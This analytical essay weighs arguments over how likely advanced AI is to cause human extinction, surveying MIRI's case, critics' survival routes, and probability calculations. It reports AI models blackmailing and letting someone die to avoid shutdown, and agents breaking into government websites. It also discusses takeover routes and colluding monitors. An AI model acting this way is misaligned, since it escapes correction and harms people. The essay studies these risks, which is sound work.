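The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for an explicit argument for AGI ruin, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* in response. He warns that nobody comes to expect ruin through a neat deduction like this one, and that people are really weighing many pieces of evidence. By AGI he means a system that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people can, and by "early" he means within five years of the moment when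 a developer correctly sees that it could build one within a year. In simplified form, his premises are:

1. An AGI that understands its situation, and doesn't value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will make early AGIs capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone if they want to.
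4. If the first three premises hold, and a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is very unlikely to come first, then early AGI is very likely to kill everyone.
5. Such a breakthrough is very unlikely to come first.

He calls the first three premises strong defaults, meaning he expects them to hold unless there is a breakthrough. MIRI's *The Problem* illustrates the first with the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. MIRI expects any AI that can complete long, difficult projects to be just as persistent, and to treat people who might switch it off as another obstacle. For the second, MIRI points out that developers can shape an AI's behaviour through training but have no reliable way to give it a particular goal or check which one it has. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but we ended up liking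 sweet and fatty food even when it harms us. For the third, Bensinger notes that competitors soon caught up with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so even if the first developer of AGI is careful, a careless one will probably follow.

Someone could accept all three defaults and still deny that they are strong enough together. Bensinger says he could respond by arguing with probabilities, or by stipulating that a strong default is one strong enough to make the fourth premise true. That would protect the fourth premise but make the first three harder to establish. If premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are each 90 percent likely given the ones before, all four hold with a probability of only 66 percent. (AI could also kill everyone in some way that the premises don't cover, so this is a lower limit.)

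Bensinger defends the fifth premise by "weakly" predicting that there will be no breakthrough in either field. He adds that this claim is stronger than he needs, because a breakthrough could still be too small. But a weak prediction can't support "very likely", so he also needs evidence that any breakthroughs would be too small. His other post gives some of that evidence. Researchers didn't seem to him to understand alignment much better in 2023 than ten years earlier, and he thought AGI could arrive in 5 or 15 years. He would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that it was 200 years away. So he thinks people could probably solve the problem with enough time, and his pessimism depends heavily on how soon he expects AGI.

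### Predicting the end but not the path

Pessimists can rarely say how AI would kill everyone, and critics see this as a weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the outcome is easier to predict than the path. In the earlier chess example, we can be confident that the engine will beat the amateur without being able to predict its moves. According to Harms, they think it is easy to predict that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, but not whether humanity will build it soon.

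In his post for MIRI, Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with Yudkowsky, in which Patel kept calling the prediction of extinction "wild". Rabuck thought that Patel saw extinction as requiring a long chain of events, while Yudkowsky saw survival as requiring one, so each expected extraordinary evidence from the other. Bensinger also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that one can reject most of the detailed assumptions in any particular scenario and still expect a bad outcome, because humans would no longer be in control.

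Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty about how the future will unfold doesn't improve our odds of survival. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can't claim a 50 percent chance of winning just because there are two outcomes. The less we trust any argument about the future, he says, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and almost none of those arrangements include people.

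He offers this as a way to build intuition and says it isn't a fully valid argument. The argument spreads probability evenly over arrangements of matter, so the result depends on the choice of cases, as it did for the cube factory. An even spread would also make it practically certain that there will be no people next year, even if nobody builds AI. We reject that conclusion because we know what keeps people alive from one year to the next. Yudkowsky can answer that a superintelligence could remove whatever keeps us alive, but it would also have to be inclined to do so, and the two sides disagree about whether it would be.

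Bensinger argues that if we picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some enormously ambitious technical goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, since most such plans would involve seizing resources and removing threats. He thinks present methods are on track to produce AI that is more like a random plan than like the work of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he adds in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. Developers select and train their systems, so the outcome is as predictable as he thinks only if selection and training do very little to keep dangerous plans out.

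This kind of prediction is also hard to test. If nearly every path leads to extinction, very different events along the way fit the forecast equally well.

### Twenty years of failed solutions

The research leaders at MIRI put the probability of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. They say the institute has studied the technical side of the problem for two decades and that the field is nowhere near being able to give a superintelligence a lasting concern for anything worthwhile. Soares has said his main reason for thinking alignment is difficult is that he has tried to do it. Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and found none. He thinks it would be a mistake for a reader to become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book.

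People who have worked on a problem for years often understand it in ways they can't fully explain to outsiders. A mathematician who has watched fifty attempted proofs fail may be right to distrust the next one before finding the error. But a commenter on Harms's essay pointed out that many other capable researchers also know of no alignment proposal they think works, yet their estimates are nowhere near 99 percent. Langosco, a safety researcher who stays at or below 90 percent, recommends the arguments of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose estimate is also lower. If they all know of the same failures, the failures alone can't explain why MIRI's estimate is so much higher.

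Another commenter replied that the others are wrong to place a lot of hope in possibilities nobody has thought of. That may be true, but it shifts the argument from the failed solutions to how much hope to place in those possibilities.

How much the failures should count depends on how surprising they would be if the problem were solvable. Suppose that if nobody can solve alignment in time, twenty years without a solution had a 95 percent chance. If somebody can solve it in time but would probably succeed late, the chance might be 70 percent. The evidence then has a strength of

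0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4

to 1, which would raise someone's probability that nobody can solve alignment in time from 50 to only 58 percent. If researchers should have succeeded nine times out of ten by now in the solvable case, the strength would be 9.5 to 1, and the probability would rise from 50 to 90 percent. For most of those twenty years, researchers had no AI systems that resembled the ones they were worried about, which makes the first calculation more plausible than the second.

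### What fills the other 90 percent?

Some pessimists respond by asking critics to defend their own low estimates. *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (Colbourn, 2023) asked people who put the chance of doom given AGI at only 1 to 10 percent what they thought would happen in the other 90 to 99 percent of cases. Colbourn said there are many detailed stories about how AI kills everyone, but few about how things go well. He found the winning entry in one competition to imagine good futures unrealistic because everyone in it showed so much restraint.

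The reversal can't rely on small shares of probability, because someone who puts doom at 5 percent and thinks of five separate ways to survive gives them an average of 19 percent each. Colbourn is asking for mechanisms that would justify shares that large.

Several of the people who answered didn't have a low estimate at all. Jeroen Willems put the chance that AI kills us this century at about 40 percent. A commenter called Pivocajs gave 75 percent, and stopped short of near certainty partly because AI might improve gradually instead of suddenly. David Johnston gave a rough calculation. He was at least 99 percent sure that developers would make a common-sense effort to keep AI under control. He put the chance at 65 percent that no sudden change in AI would make the usual methods fail, so that this effort would turn out to be enough. He gave 70 percent to human politics then also producing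 an acceptable outcome:

0.99 × 0.65 × 0.70 ≈ 0.45

He added a somewhat smaller amount for worlds in which the problem is harder but people also try harder. His 70 percent includes bad outcomes unrelated to misaligned AI, so his estimate of the chance of avoiding disaster from misalignment is higher than the total suggests.

Matthew Barnett gave the most detailed story. In it, AI improves without sudden leaps, so researchers know roughly what to expect. Governments regulate AI before it can take over, and companies spend billions on safety to pass inspections. Training usually makes AI friendly, because being good is simpler to learn than pretending to be good, and the remaining faults are small. Eventually AI does almost every job, including management, and people retire on generous welfare payments in a world that AI effectively controls.

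Barnett put the chance that AI suddenly takes over and kills everyone in the single digits, but he gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over long periods. Colbourn later found an earlier post by Barnett that told a similar story with a worse ending, in which the AIs' values slowly drift until the AIs stop listening to humans. Barnett had called this "somewhat likely" but not more than 50 percent likely, mainly because people could ask AI to help them foresee and prevent it. So a forecaster could count his story as survival or as doom, depending on the forecast's deadline and whether it includes disempowerment.

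Titotal listed eight ways to survive, and Colbourn answered each one:

| Titotal's way to survive | Colbourn's reply |
|---|---|
| AGI has serious flaws and can't take over the world | The question assumes that we have AGI |
| Monitoring and enforcement make conquest too difficult | Even military computer security isn't watertight |
| Harmless AGIs defeat the rogue ones | Why would the first ones be harmless? |
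| Specialised programs work better, so people abandon AGI | The success of GPT-4 makes this very unlikely |
| Developers must solve alignment before they can build AGI | So far "good enough" alignment has worked only because AI is weaker than us |
| Alignment is surprisingly easy | Nobody has made the breakthroughs that would suggest this |
| Smaller disasters lead to a ban | He hopes so |
| There isn't enough computing power | About $10 billion might buy enough |

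Colbourn is right that some of these ways don't answer his question, because his condition isn't met if people abandon AGI or can't afford to run it. These possibilities can still count against someone like Soares, whose estimate is unconditional. Titotal defended the first way by saying that a computer copy of a flat-Earther's mind would be an AGI but too muddled to kill everyone. Colbourn replied that the copy wouldn't believe in a flat Earth for long if it could use every satellite and think for thousands of years each month.

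Colbourn also asked how anyone could solve alignment with no failures. Joshua Blake answered that he didn't need a solution with no failures, because he wasn't claiming the risk was zero. Titotal pointed out that an AI can have imperfect values without wanting to kill everyone. Colbourn thought this difference was smaller than it looks, since an AI that avoids genocide today must keep avoiding it forever, even as its values change.

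Blake thought most arguments for doom depend on AI pursuing some goal single-mindedly, so doom can't be more likely than AI of that kind. He considered such AI unlikely because most specific hypotheses turn out to be wrong. Colbourn replied that the specific hypothesis is that AI won't be like this, because nearly any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power. They disagreed about which possibility needs evidence, and neither could settle that by calling the other's view specific.

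Evan Murphy put the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 20 percent if one of the more cautious companies builds AGI first, and above 50 percent if a less cautious one does or if the first company can't stop others from following. He hoped that people training such systems would see ways to align them that researchers can't see from a distance. If he is right, MIRI's two decades of failure are weaker evidence of what those people will achieve. Colbourn called this a reckless gamble, and Murphy agreed that even a 1 percent risk of extinction would be unacceptable.

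The simplest answer came from a commenter called Sanjay, who said that someone can put doom below 10 percent without being able to describe what would happen otherwise. Similarly, a homeowner can be 99 percent sure that the house won't burn down this year without predicting what will happen in it instead. But the homeowner has fire statistics, and would need some other reason for confidence if nobody had ever lived in a house before. Soares can likewise believe that some obstacle will stop humanity without saying which one, but he too needs evidence for the total probability.

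## How strong is the evidence for each alternative?

An estimate above 90 percent is wrong if any single way of avoiding extinction has a better than 10 percent chance of happening. Critics suggest several. AI might stop improving before it becomes dangerous, governments might ban it, or alignment might work. A frightening accident might make people act in time. A hostile AI might be unable to kill everyone, or it might take over and leave people alive.

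Most of the evidence comes from AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence and from a few months of politics, but the forecasts cover decades. This evidence should therefore change our estimates only modestly in either direction.

### Progress stops

A technical plateau would prevent extinction only if AI stayed too weak to be dangerous until the forecast's deadline. This possibility counts only against unconditional estimates, such as the one Soares gave in 2022.

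The probability of extinction depends heavily on the deadline. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The dates range from 2027 to 2047. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2032 in April 2026, and AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047. Anyone who accepts the 2047 median thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the technology won't arrive by then, so they can't also be 90 percent sure that a superintelligence will kill everyone by 2047.

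With a deadline of 2100, the answer depends on which forecast we believe. Suppose the chance of success is the same every year. If there are even odds over the 24 years from 2023 to 2047, the chance that nothing has arrived by 2100 is

0.5^(77/24) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent. The Metaculus median implies even odds over only six years, from 2026 to 2032, and then the chance is

0.5^(74/6) ≈ 0.0002

or one in 5,000. Both figures are probably too low. If transformative AI still hadn't arrived in 2060, we would suspect an obstacle that nobody had foreseen, and we would lower the chance for every later year.

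Growiec and Prettner write that AI progress could be held back by energy shortages, weak electricity grids, the difficulty of cooling data centres, and limits to how small chips can get, though they think enough investment could overcome some of these. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares answer such doubts by arguing that no law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than brains, that companies expect enormous profits, and that AI could speed up AI research. These are good reasons to doubt that progress will stop forever, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will take thirty years longer than companies hope.

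The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts the claim in the book's title but bets that nobody will build the kind of AI the book describes. The reviewer expects current projects to produce AI that is superhuman at some things but nowhere near a general superintelligence with its own long-term plans. The reviewer admits that the trend gives sceptics little support, because AI keeps improving on every measure we have.

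In 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. Even a summary of its reasoning took up 125 pages. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a researcher who works at OpenAI and Harvard but speaks for neither, cites this as proof that current models can make and carry out long plans. A mathematical proof is easier to check than a plan for running a company or winning a war, so the result doesn't show that AI could manage those. But nobody can now count on AI being unable to work on one problem for long.

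Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds AI that could seize power. That figure includes the chance of a worldwide ban, so he must put the chance of a permanent plateau below 10 percent.

### Governments stop it

The chance of a lasting ban is also a reason to lower only unconditional estimates of extinction. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI in general. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about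 serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that he said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

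None of this limits how powerful an AI anyone may build. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that AI was almost entirely positive and that he would not permit any "globalist" regulation meant to control or suffocate it, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Xi asked for closer cooperation to keep AI under human control, which is far from asking for a ban.

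However, a few months of diplomacy are poor evidence about the next seventy years. There was no treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1956, but there was one by 1968. Yudkowsky and Soares want a similar treaty for AI that would provide for monitoring most of the world's high-performance AI chips and would shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

The nuclear example also shows how strict such a treaty would have to be. Many people still consider the nuclear treaty a success, even though India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since 1968. If one of those countries had built a hostile superintelligence instead, the treaty would have failed completely.

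Growiec and Prettner point out that every competitor has a reason to keep developing AI no matter what the others do, so even a complete halt in the United States would fail if China carried on. The reviewer in The Argument doubts that the world will give up the benefits that AI companies promise unless somebody proves that superintelligence is possible, close and uncontrollable. Kraus is more hopeful about public opinion. He expects visible harms well before superintelligence, such as lost jobs, scams using faked video, and terrorist attacks with biological weapons, and thinks they could lead to much stronger regulation.

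A pause of a few years defeats only a forecast with a near deadline. With a deadline of 2100, a ban has to survive many changes of government. Suppose one starts in 2030 and has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of lasting until 2100 is

0.97^70 ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent. Governments would then have to be at least 84 percent likely to agree to the ban for the whole route to have a 10 percent chance. If the yearly chance of collapse is only 1 percent, the ban has a 49 percent chance of lasting, and a 20 percent chance of agreement is enough. Nobody has the evidence to tell these two cases apart. A critic therefore can't establish that a ban has a 10 percent chance, and a forecaster can't use Trump's speech to show that it has only 1 or 2.

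Even a ban that later collapsed might save humanity if researchers used the time to solve alignment. Harms says this is MIRI's greatest hope, though humanity's survival would then be due to alignment.

Governments can also lower the risk without banning anything. In 2023, Paul Christiano guessed that AI had a 22 percent chance of taking over, given the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. His guess was about 50 percent with no policy effort, though he added that "no effort" is hard to define.

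### Alignment works well enough

Successful alignment counts against every kind of estimate, except that success with a new method wouldn't contradict the book's title claim.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, by an OpenAI and Harvard researcher, argues that the failures of current models have a reassuring limit, which it calls "bounded misalignment". A model may lie, cheat, or break rules that its user would obviously want it to keep, but its failures relate to the task. It doesn't pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. If this remains true of stronger systems, people can use one AI to watch another. If each monitor misses a dangerous act 20 percent of the time, three monitors that make independent mistakes would all miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. That protection disappears if the monitors are secretly on the other AI's side,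 because all three would then let the act through every time.

The researcher can't rule out that scheming will appear in more capable models, and thinks bounded misalignment will also be dangerous once people rely on AI for more important work. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. The break-ins are evidence that developers can't yet reliably keep their systems within limits, even if the agents were only trying to finish a task and had no hidden goal.

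Another danger arises when AI helps build its own successors. The researcher thinks misalignment will then either shrink or grow as the models improve, since it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly the same. If some measure of misalignment grows by 10 percent with each new model, it will be nearly seven times as large after twenty models, whereas if it shrinks by 10 percent each time, only about an eighth will remain. The researcher believes that enough work and money can make it shrink, but doesn't claim to be certain.

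Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic because training rewards AIs for behaving in ways people like, and so far it has mostly produced AIs that people like. He also discusses the best-known evidence against this, an Anthropic experiment in which models used blackmail, and even let someone die, to avoid being shut down. He cites a Google DeepMind finding that the models were confused about what they were supposed to do and stopped resisting when someone asked them to. Harms agrees that confusion could easily explain the blackmail.

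He disputes that good behaviour in a weak AI tells us much about a strong one. He thinks present models look friendly mainly because they lack the power to do serious harm. Training by approval also teaches an AI to please its trainers, which isn't the same as being good. He says that an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery.

A commenter on the blogger's review described an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze. During training, they always put the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it towards the corner. It had learned a rule that worked perfectly in training but was not the one the researchers intended. Developers of large models know about this problem and can vary the training, but Harms doubts they can include situations involving technologies that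 nobody has invented yet.

The probability of extinction depends partly on how accurate alignment has to be. Harms asks whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has the right position on difficult ethical questions. One reader thought this was the wrong test, because an AI only needs principles good enough to act well and avoid irreversible mistakes. Avoiding extinction requires even less, since an AI with slightly wrong values might take permanent control and still leave people alive.

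Growiec and Prettner add that an AI must also stay aligned. Our understanding of what is good for us changes, and an AI may change too as it improves itself. They call an AI corrigible if it can correct its goals in the light of new information and keep them from going wrong when it upgrades itself. Let m be the probability that an AI is misaligned when it takes over, and c the probability that an AI which starts out aligned isn't corrigible. Then

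P(doom given takeover) = m + (1 − m) × c

If both are 50 percent, the result is 75 percent. A critic who gives alignment a 50 percent chance should therefore say whether they mean alignment at the start or alignment that lasts. "Takeover" here includes people voluntarily handing over their decisions, and "doom" includes permanent disempowerment.

Kraus thinks the main question is whether there will be a sharp break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect one, and compare it to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. If they are right, good results with today's models prove little about later ones. Without a sharp break, engineers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Kraus finds no good argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book for expecting the break. He adds that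 evolution, their favourite comparison, had no engineers who could stop halfway, run tests and change the design.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell a right solution from a wrong one. Kraus thinks there could be an earlier period when AI is good enough to have useful ideas for alignment research and still safe enough to use.

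Someone who starts at a 50 percent chance that alignment will work needs evidence favouring failure by 9 to 1 to drop to 10 percent, and by 49 to 1 to drop to 2 percent. The break-ins and the maze experiment aren't nearly that strong, because we would expect some failures of this kind even if researchers eventually succeeded. The friendly behaviour of current models is equally weak evidence that alignment will work. People who put the chance of success below 10 percent must therefore rely mostly on the theoretical arguments for a sharp break, or on a low starting point.

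### A scare makes people act

An AI too weak to defeat humanity may first try something terrible and fail. Bentham's Bulldog expects at least one incident worse than Chernobyl before any AI could take over the world. He considers the risks of nuclear power very low, yet several countries turned against it after Chernobyl, and he thinks people would react more strongly to an AI that had just killed millions. If the scare came from a weaker AI and led to a ban, nobody would build a superintelligence, so this route too would count only against an estimate that doesn't assume superintelligence gets built.

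Harms accepts that there will be a frightening period, but he doubts that the fear will move enough people to act in time, and remarks that countries are still building nuclear power stations. He thinks that if an AI released a biological weapon, governments would probably shut down civilian research and then race each other to build superintelligence in state-run projects. A disaster could therefore increase the danger, because a government that has seen how powerful a weapon is may want it more.

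They also disagree about how bad a warning must be. Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough. Harms replied that AIs are already knowingly committing crimes, such as cryptocurrency scams. People may get used to such crimes if each is only slightly worse than the last.

The book's story supports Harms only under unlikely assumptions. In it, an AI called Sable causes a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects a machine. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where everyone knows what such an AI can do. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", and Kraus replies that this claim would need a book of its own.

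The break-ins at government websites in 2026 were a small test of how governments respond to AI incidents. They drew attention to agents that act without supervision, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. The two governments did not agree to restrict such agents or to stop building stronger ones. This fits the pessimists' view, but nobody died in the break-ins, so the response to them is very little evidence of how governments would respond to thousands of deaths.

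This route requires a warning that is serious enough, comes early enough, and leads to a lasting response. If each of these has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before, the route has a 12.5 percent chance, just above the 10 percent threshold. At 25 percent each, it has a 1.6 percent chance. The evidence can't exclude either figure. The first step also depends, as alignment does, on whether there is a sharp break between harmless and deadly AI. If there is, there may be no warning at all.

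### The AI can't win

A hostile superintelligence might try to kill everyone and fail. Bentham's Bulldog points out that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, couldn't have conquered the world, least of all without a body. The civilisations that conquered others had armies and industries as well as good ideas. Harms answers that software can copy itself, move around the world instantly, earn money, hire people and control machines, and that it could use "robots with guns" if it couldn't invent anything exotic.

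The reviewer in The Argument compares plans to trap a superintelligence with five-year-olds' plans to steal cookies. Small children don't know which clues will give them away, so they can exploit a parent's inattention but can hardly ever outwit the parent. The reviewer also doubts that people would follow a good plan if they had one, since many already copy code from an AI and run it without checking what it does.

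This picture is persuasive for an AI far more capable than us, but the first dangerous AI might be only slightly more capable. Kraus thinks such an AI could struggle to invent new weapons quickly, even if it were very good at working with existing data. He lists obstacles people could put in its way: companies could guard their models better against theft, biological laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful system writes or stores in memory.

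A single failure wouldn't settle the matter. If every attempt at a takeover had only a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would all fail with a probability of

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent. To save humanity, a failed attempt has to lead people to shut down the dangerous systems, or the defences have to keep up with AI permanently. In the first case, what saves us is the warning, and we shouldn't also count the AI's weakness as a separate route.

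The defences might keep up if there were many powerful AIs and none could defeat the rest. Kraus suggests that by the time a superintelligence appears, there could be billions of capable AI agents with reasons to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents could cooperate and leave humans out. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this, since only some of the agents would have to refuse to cooperate.

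Growiec and Prettner doubt that a balance among AIs would last. An AI, unlike a person, can run copies of itself on every computer it controls, so a small lead could grow until one system dominated. They add that even a lasting balance would be bad for human power and access to resources. If a balance happened to leave people alive, they could still be disempowered.

The case for a figure above 10 percent depends on AI's abilities rising slowly enough to give people time to improve their defences. If AI went from roughly human to vastly superhuman in a few months, a figure of 1 or 2 percent would be easier to justify.

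### A takeover that people survive

An AI could take control of the world without killing everyone in it, which counts only against estimates of extinction.

Christiano distinguishes AI takeover from mass death in his 2023 guesses. He gives takeover a 22 percent chance, which includes an 11 percent chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He thinks people might survive a takeover because AI systems could care about them a little, for example from having absorbed ordinary human morality. But he is much more pessimistic about humanity's future than his figures for deaths alone would suggest, since he sees a 46 percent chance that humanity somehow ruins its future irreversibly within those ten years. He also warns that his numbers change from day to day and should be read as having only "0.5 significant figures".

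Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If a misaligned AI with complete power had no reason at all to keep people alive, he expects that they would die, probably as a side effect of its industry. For example, it might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the Earth apart for materials. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion into space by less than a month, and would use less than a billionth of all the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about us even slightly might therefore keep us alive.

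It could have other reasons to pay. It might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing us. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act as the other would wish, because each predicts that the other will do the same. He calls the whole subject very speculative, and his estimate has several parts:

- There is an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive.
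- There is a 20 percent chance that a small reason isn't enough, perhaps because the AI is impatient, makes mistakes, or has to compete with other AIs. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 percent, for a small reason that exists and is enough.
- After allowing for stronger reasons and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts extinction through industrial expansion at 15 percent.
- He adds about 4 percent for an AI that actively wants to kill people, and 5 percent for extinction during the takeover itself.

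He puts the total chance of extinction after a misaligned takeover at roughly 25 percent. He expects about 35 percent of people to die in the cases without extinction, so on average a takeover kills about half of humanity. On these numbers, the chance of extinction from a misaligned takeover is at most about 25 percent, even if the takeover is certain. But survival could mean living in a shelter on a ruined planet.

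A reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The reader put the chance that the AI would have even a small reason to spare us at 10 to 15 percent at most, because training good enough to make an AI care about real people would probably also prevent a takeover. Partly successful training might produce an AI that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work all day. The reader thought trade with aliens was more likely, but only if many of them cared about humans in particular and wouldn't accept other happy beings as a substitute.

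Suppose a severe critic of Greenblatt's numbers gives only a 10 percent chance that the AI has a small reason to keep people alive, but accepts Greenblatt's view that such a reason would be enough four times in five. People would then survive a takeover 8 percent of the time and go extinct in the other 92 percent. To put extinction above 90 percent, the critic must still be about 98 percent sure of a takeover, which leaves only about 2 percent for all the other routes.

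Another LessWrong commenter questioned whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would use a small share of its resources on them. An AI that prefers to keep the Earth intact when asked once may have to make that choice many times during a long project. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of choosing differently each time, the probability that the Earth survives 1,000 choices is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent. This calculation assumes that the choices are independent, which is doubtful, since an AI could make one decision and keep to it. The AI might also prefer another use for the Earth, such as improving the ecosystem by removing us.

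In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight an AI whose factories were making the planet uninhabitable, so the AI would have to disarm them almost at once or defeat them in a war. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He gives a 63 percent chance that a superintelligence kills fewer than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die on average, while Greenblatt expects 50 percent.

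None of these numbers comes from observation. No AI has had the chance to choose between humanity and a faster expansion into space, and we can learn little from the behaviour of chatbots about what an AI with that choice would do. The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity is still a real reason to doubt that extinction is almost certain after a takeover. To put the chance of survival near 1 or 2 percent, a forecaster has to be very sure that misaligned AI would either not care about people at all or care in a way that didn't help them.

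### What they have in common

Several routes depend on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. Slow progress would give researchers systems to learn from, make a warning more likely, and let defences improve, while a sudden leap would make all three less likely. A critic therefore can't treat alignment, warnings and defence as independent.

A plateau and a ban are less closely connected. Slow progress makes a plateau more likely and gives governments more time to agree on a ban, but it may also give them less reason to. A failure of alignment might frighten governments into a ban, but it would make a merciful takeover less likely if the reader of Greenblatt's notes is right that the same training has to produce both alignment and mercy.

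The table gives published probabilities for the routes. They come from different people with different assumptions, so multiplying them together would make no sense. Kraus gives no probability for a balance among many AIs, and neither do Growiec and Prettner. The last column shows which kind of estimate each route counts against.

| Route | Published probability | Conditional on | Counts against |
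|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives after 2047 | 50% (AI researchers, cited by Growiec and Prettner) | No major disruption to science | Unconditional estimates |
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power, because of a plateau or a ban | 10% (Bentham's Bulldog) | Nothing | Unconditional estimates |
| Ordinary training is enough for alignment | 70% (Bentham's Bulldog) | Somebody builds such AI | All estimates |
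| Better methods are enough for alignment | 70% (Bentham's Bulldog) | Ordinary training isn't enough | All estimates, except claims about present methods only |
| People shut AI down after a scare | 50 to 60% (Bentham's Bulldog) | Somebody builds such AI and alignment fails | Unconditional estimates, if the scare comes before superintelligence |
| AI can't defeat humanity | 20% (Bentham's Bulldog) | Alignment fails and nobody stops the AI | All estimates, unless people survive without power |
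| AI doesn't take over, for any reason | 78% (Christiano) | Nothing | Unconditional estimates |
| Most people survive a takeover | About 50% (Christiano) | AI takes over | Estimates of extinction only |
| At least some people survive a takeover | About 75% (Greenblatt, for Redwood Research) | Misaligned AI takes over | Estimates of extinction only |
| AI has even a small reason to spare people | At most 10 to 15% (a reader of Greenblatt's notes) | Misaligned AI takes over | Estimates of extinction only |

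## How far should doubt about one's own model lower the estimate?

A forecaster could have a good answer to every survival route on the critics' list and still be wrong about AI for a reason nobody has thought of. Someone who puts extinction at 95 percent has 5 percent left to cover all the alternatives and every possible mistake in the reasoning. A critic who can't say which step is wrong may still think 5 percent is too little.

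*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for such mistakes. It considers the opposite kind of estimate, a safety report that puts the chance of a disaster close to zero. Suppose the chance is one in a billion if the report's argument is sound. Even careful arguments sometimes contain errors. If this one has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

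"Probing the Improbable" gives examples of several kinds of error. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because physicists of his day didn't know about radioactivity. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument about superintelligence could go wrong in any of these ways, and nobody can check it against a real superintelligence first.

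### If the argument fails

As Ord and colleagues point out, doubt about an argument lowers extremely high estimates just as it raises extremely low ones. Let M mean that the forecaster's model is sound, where "model" covers the whole argument for the estimate. Then

P(E) = P(E given M) × P(M) + P(E given not M) × P(not M)

P(M) is the forecaster's trust in the model. P(E given not M) is a fallback, the probability of extinction if the model turns out to be wrong. If the model gives 99 percent, the forecaster trusts it at 80 percent, and the fallback is 30 percent, the result is

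0.99 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.852

or about 85 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the fallback, and how much trust the forecaster needs to stay at 90 percent.

| Extinction if the model is wrong | Estimate with 80% trust | Trust needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 91% |
| 30% | 85% | 87% |
| 50% | 89% | 82% |
| 80% | 95% | 53% |

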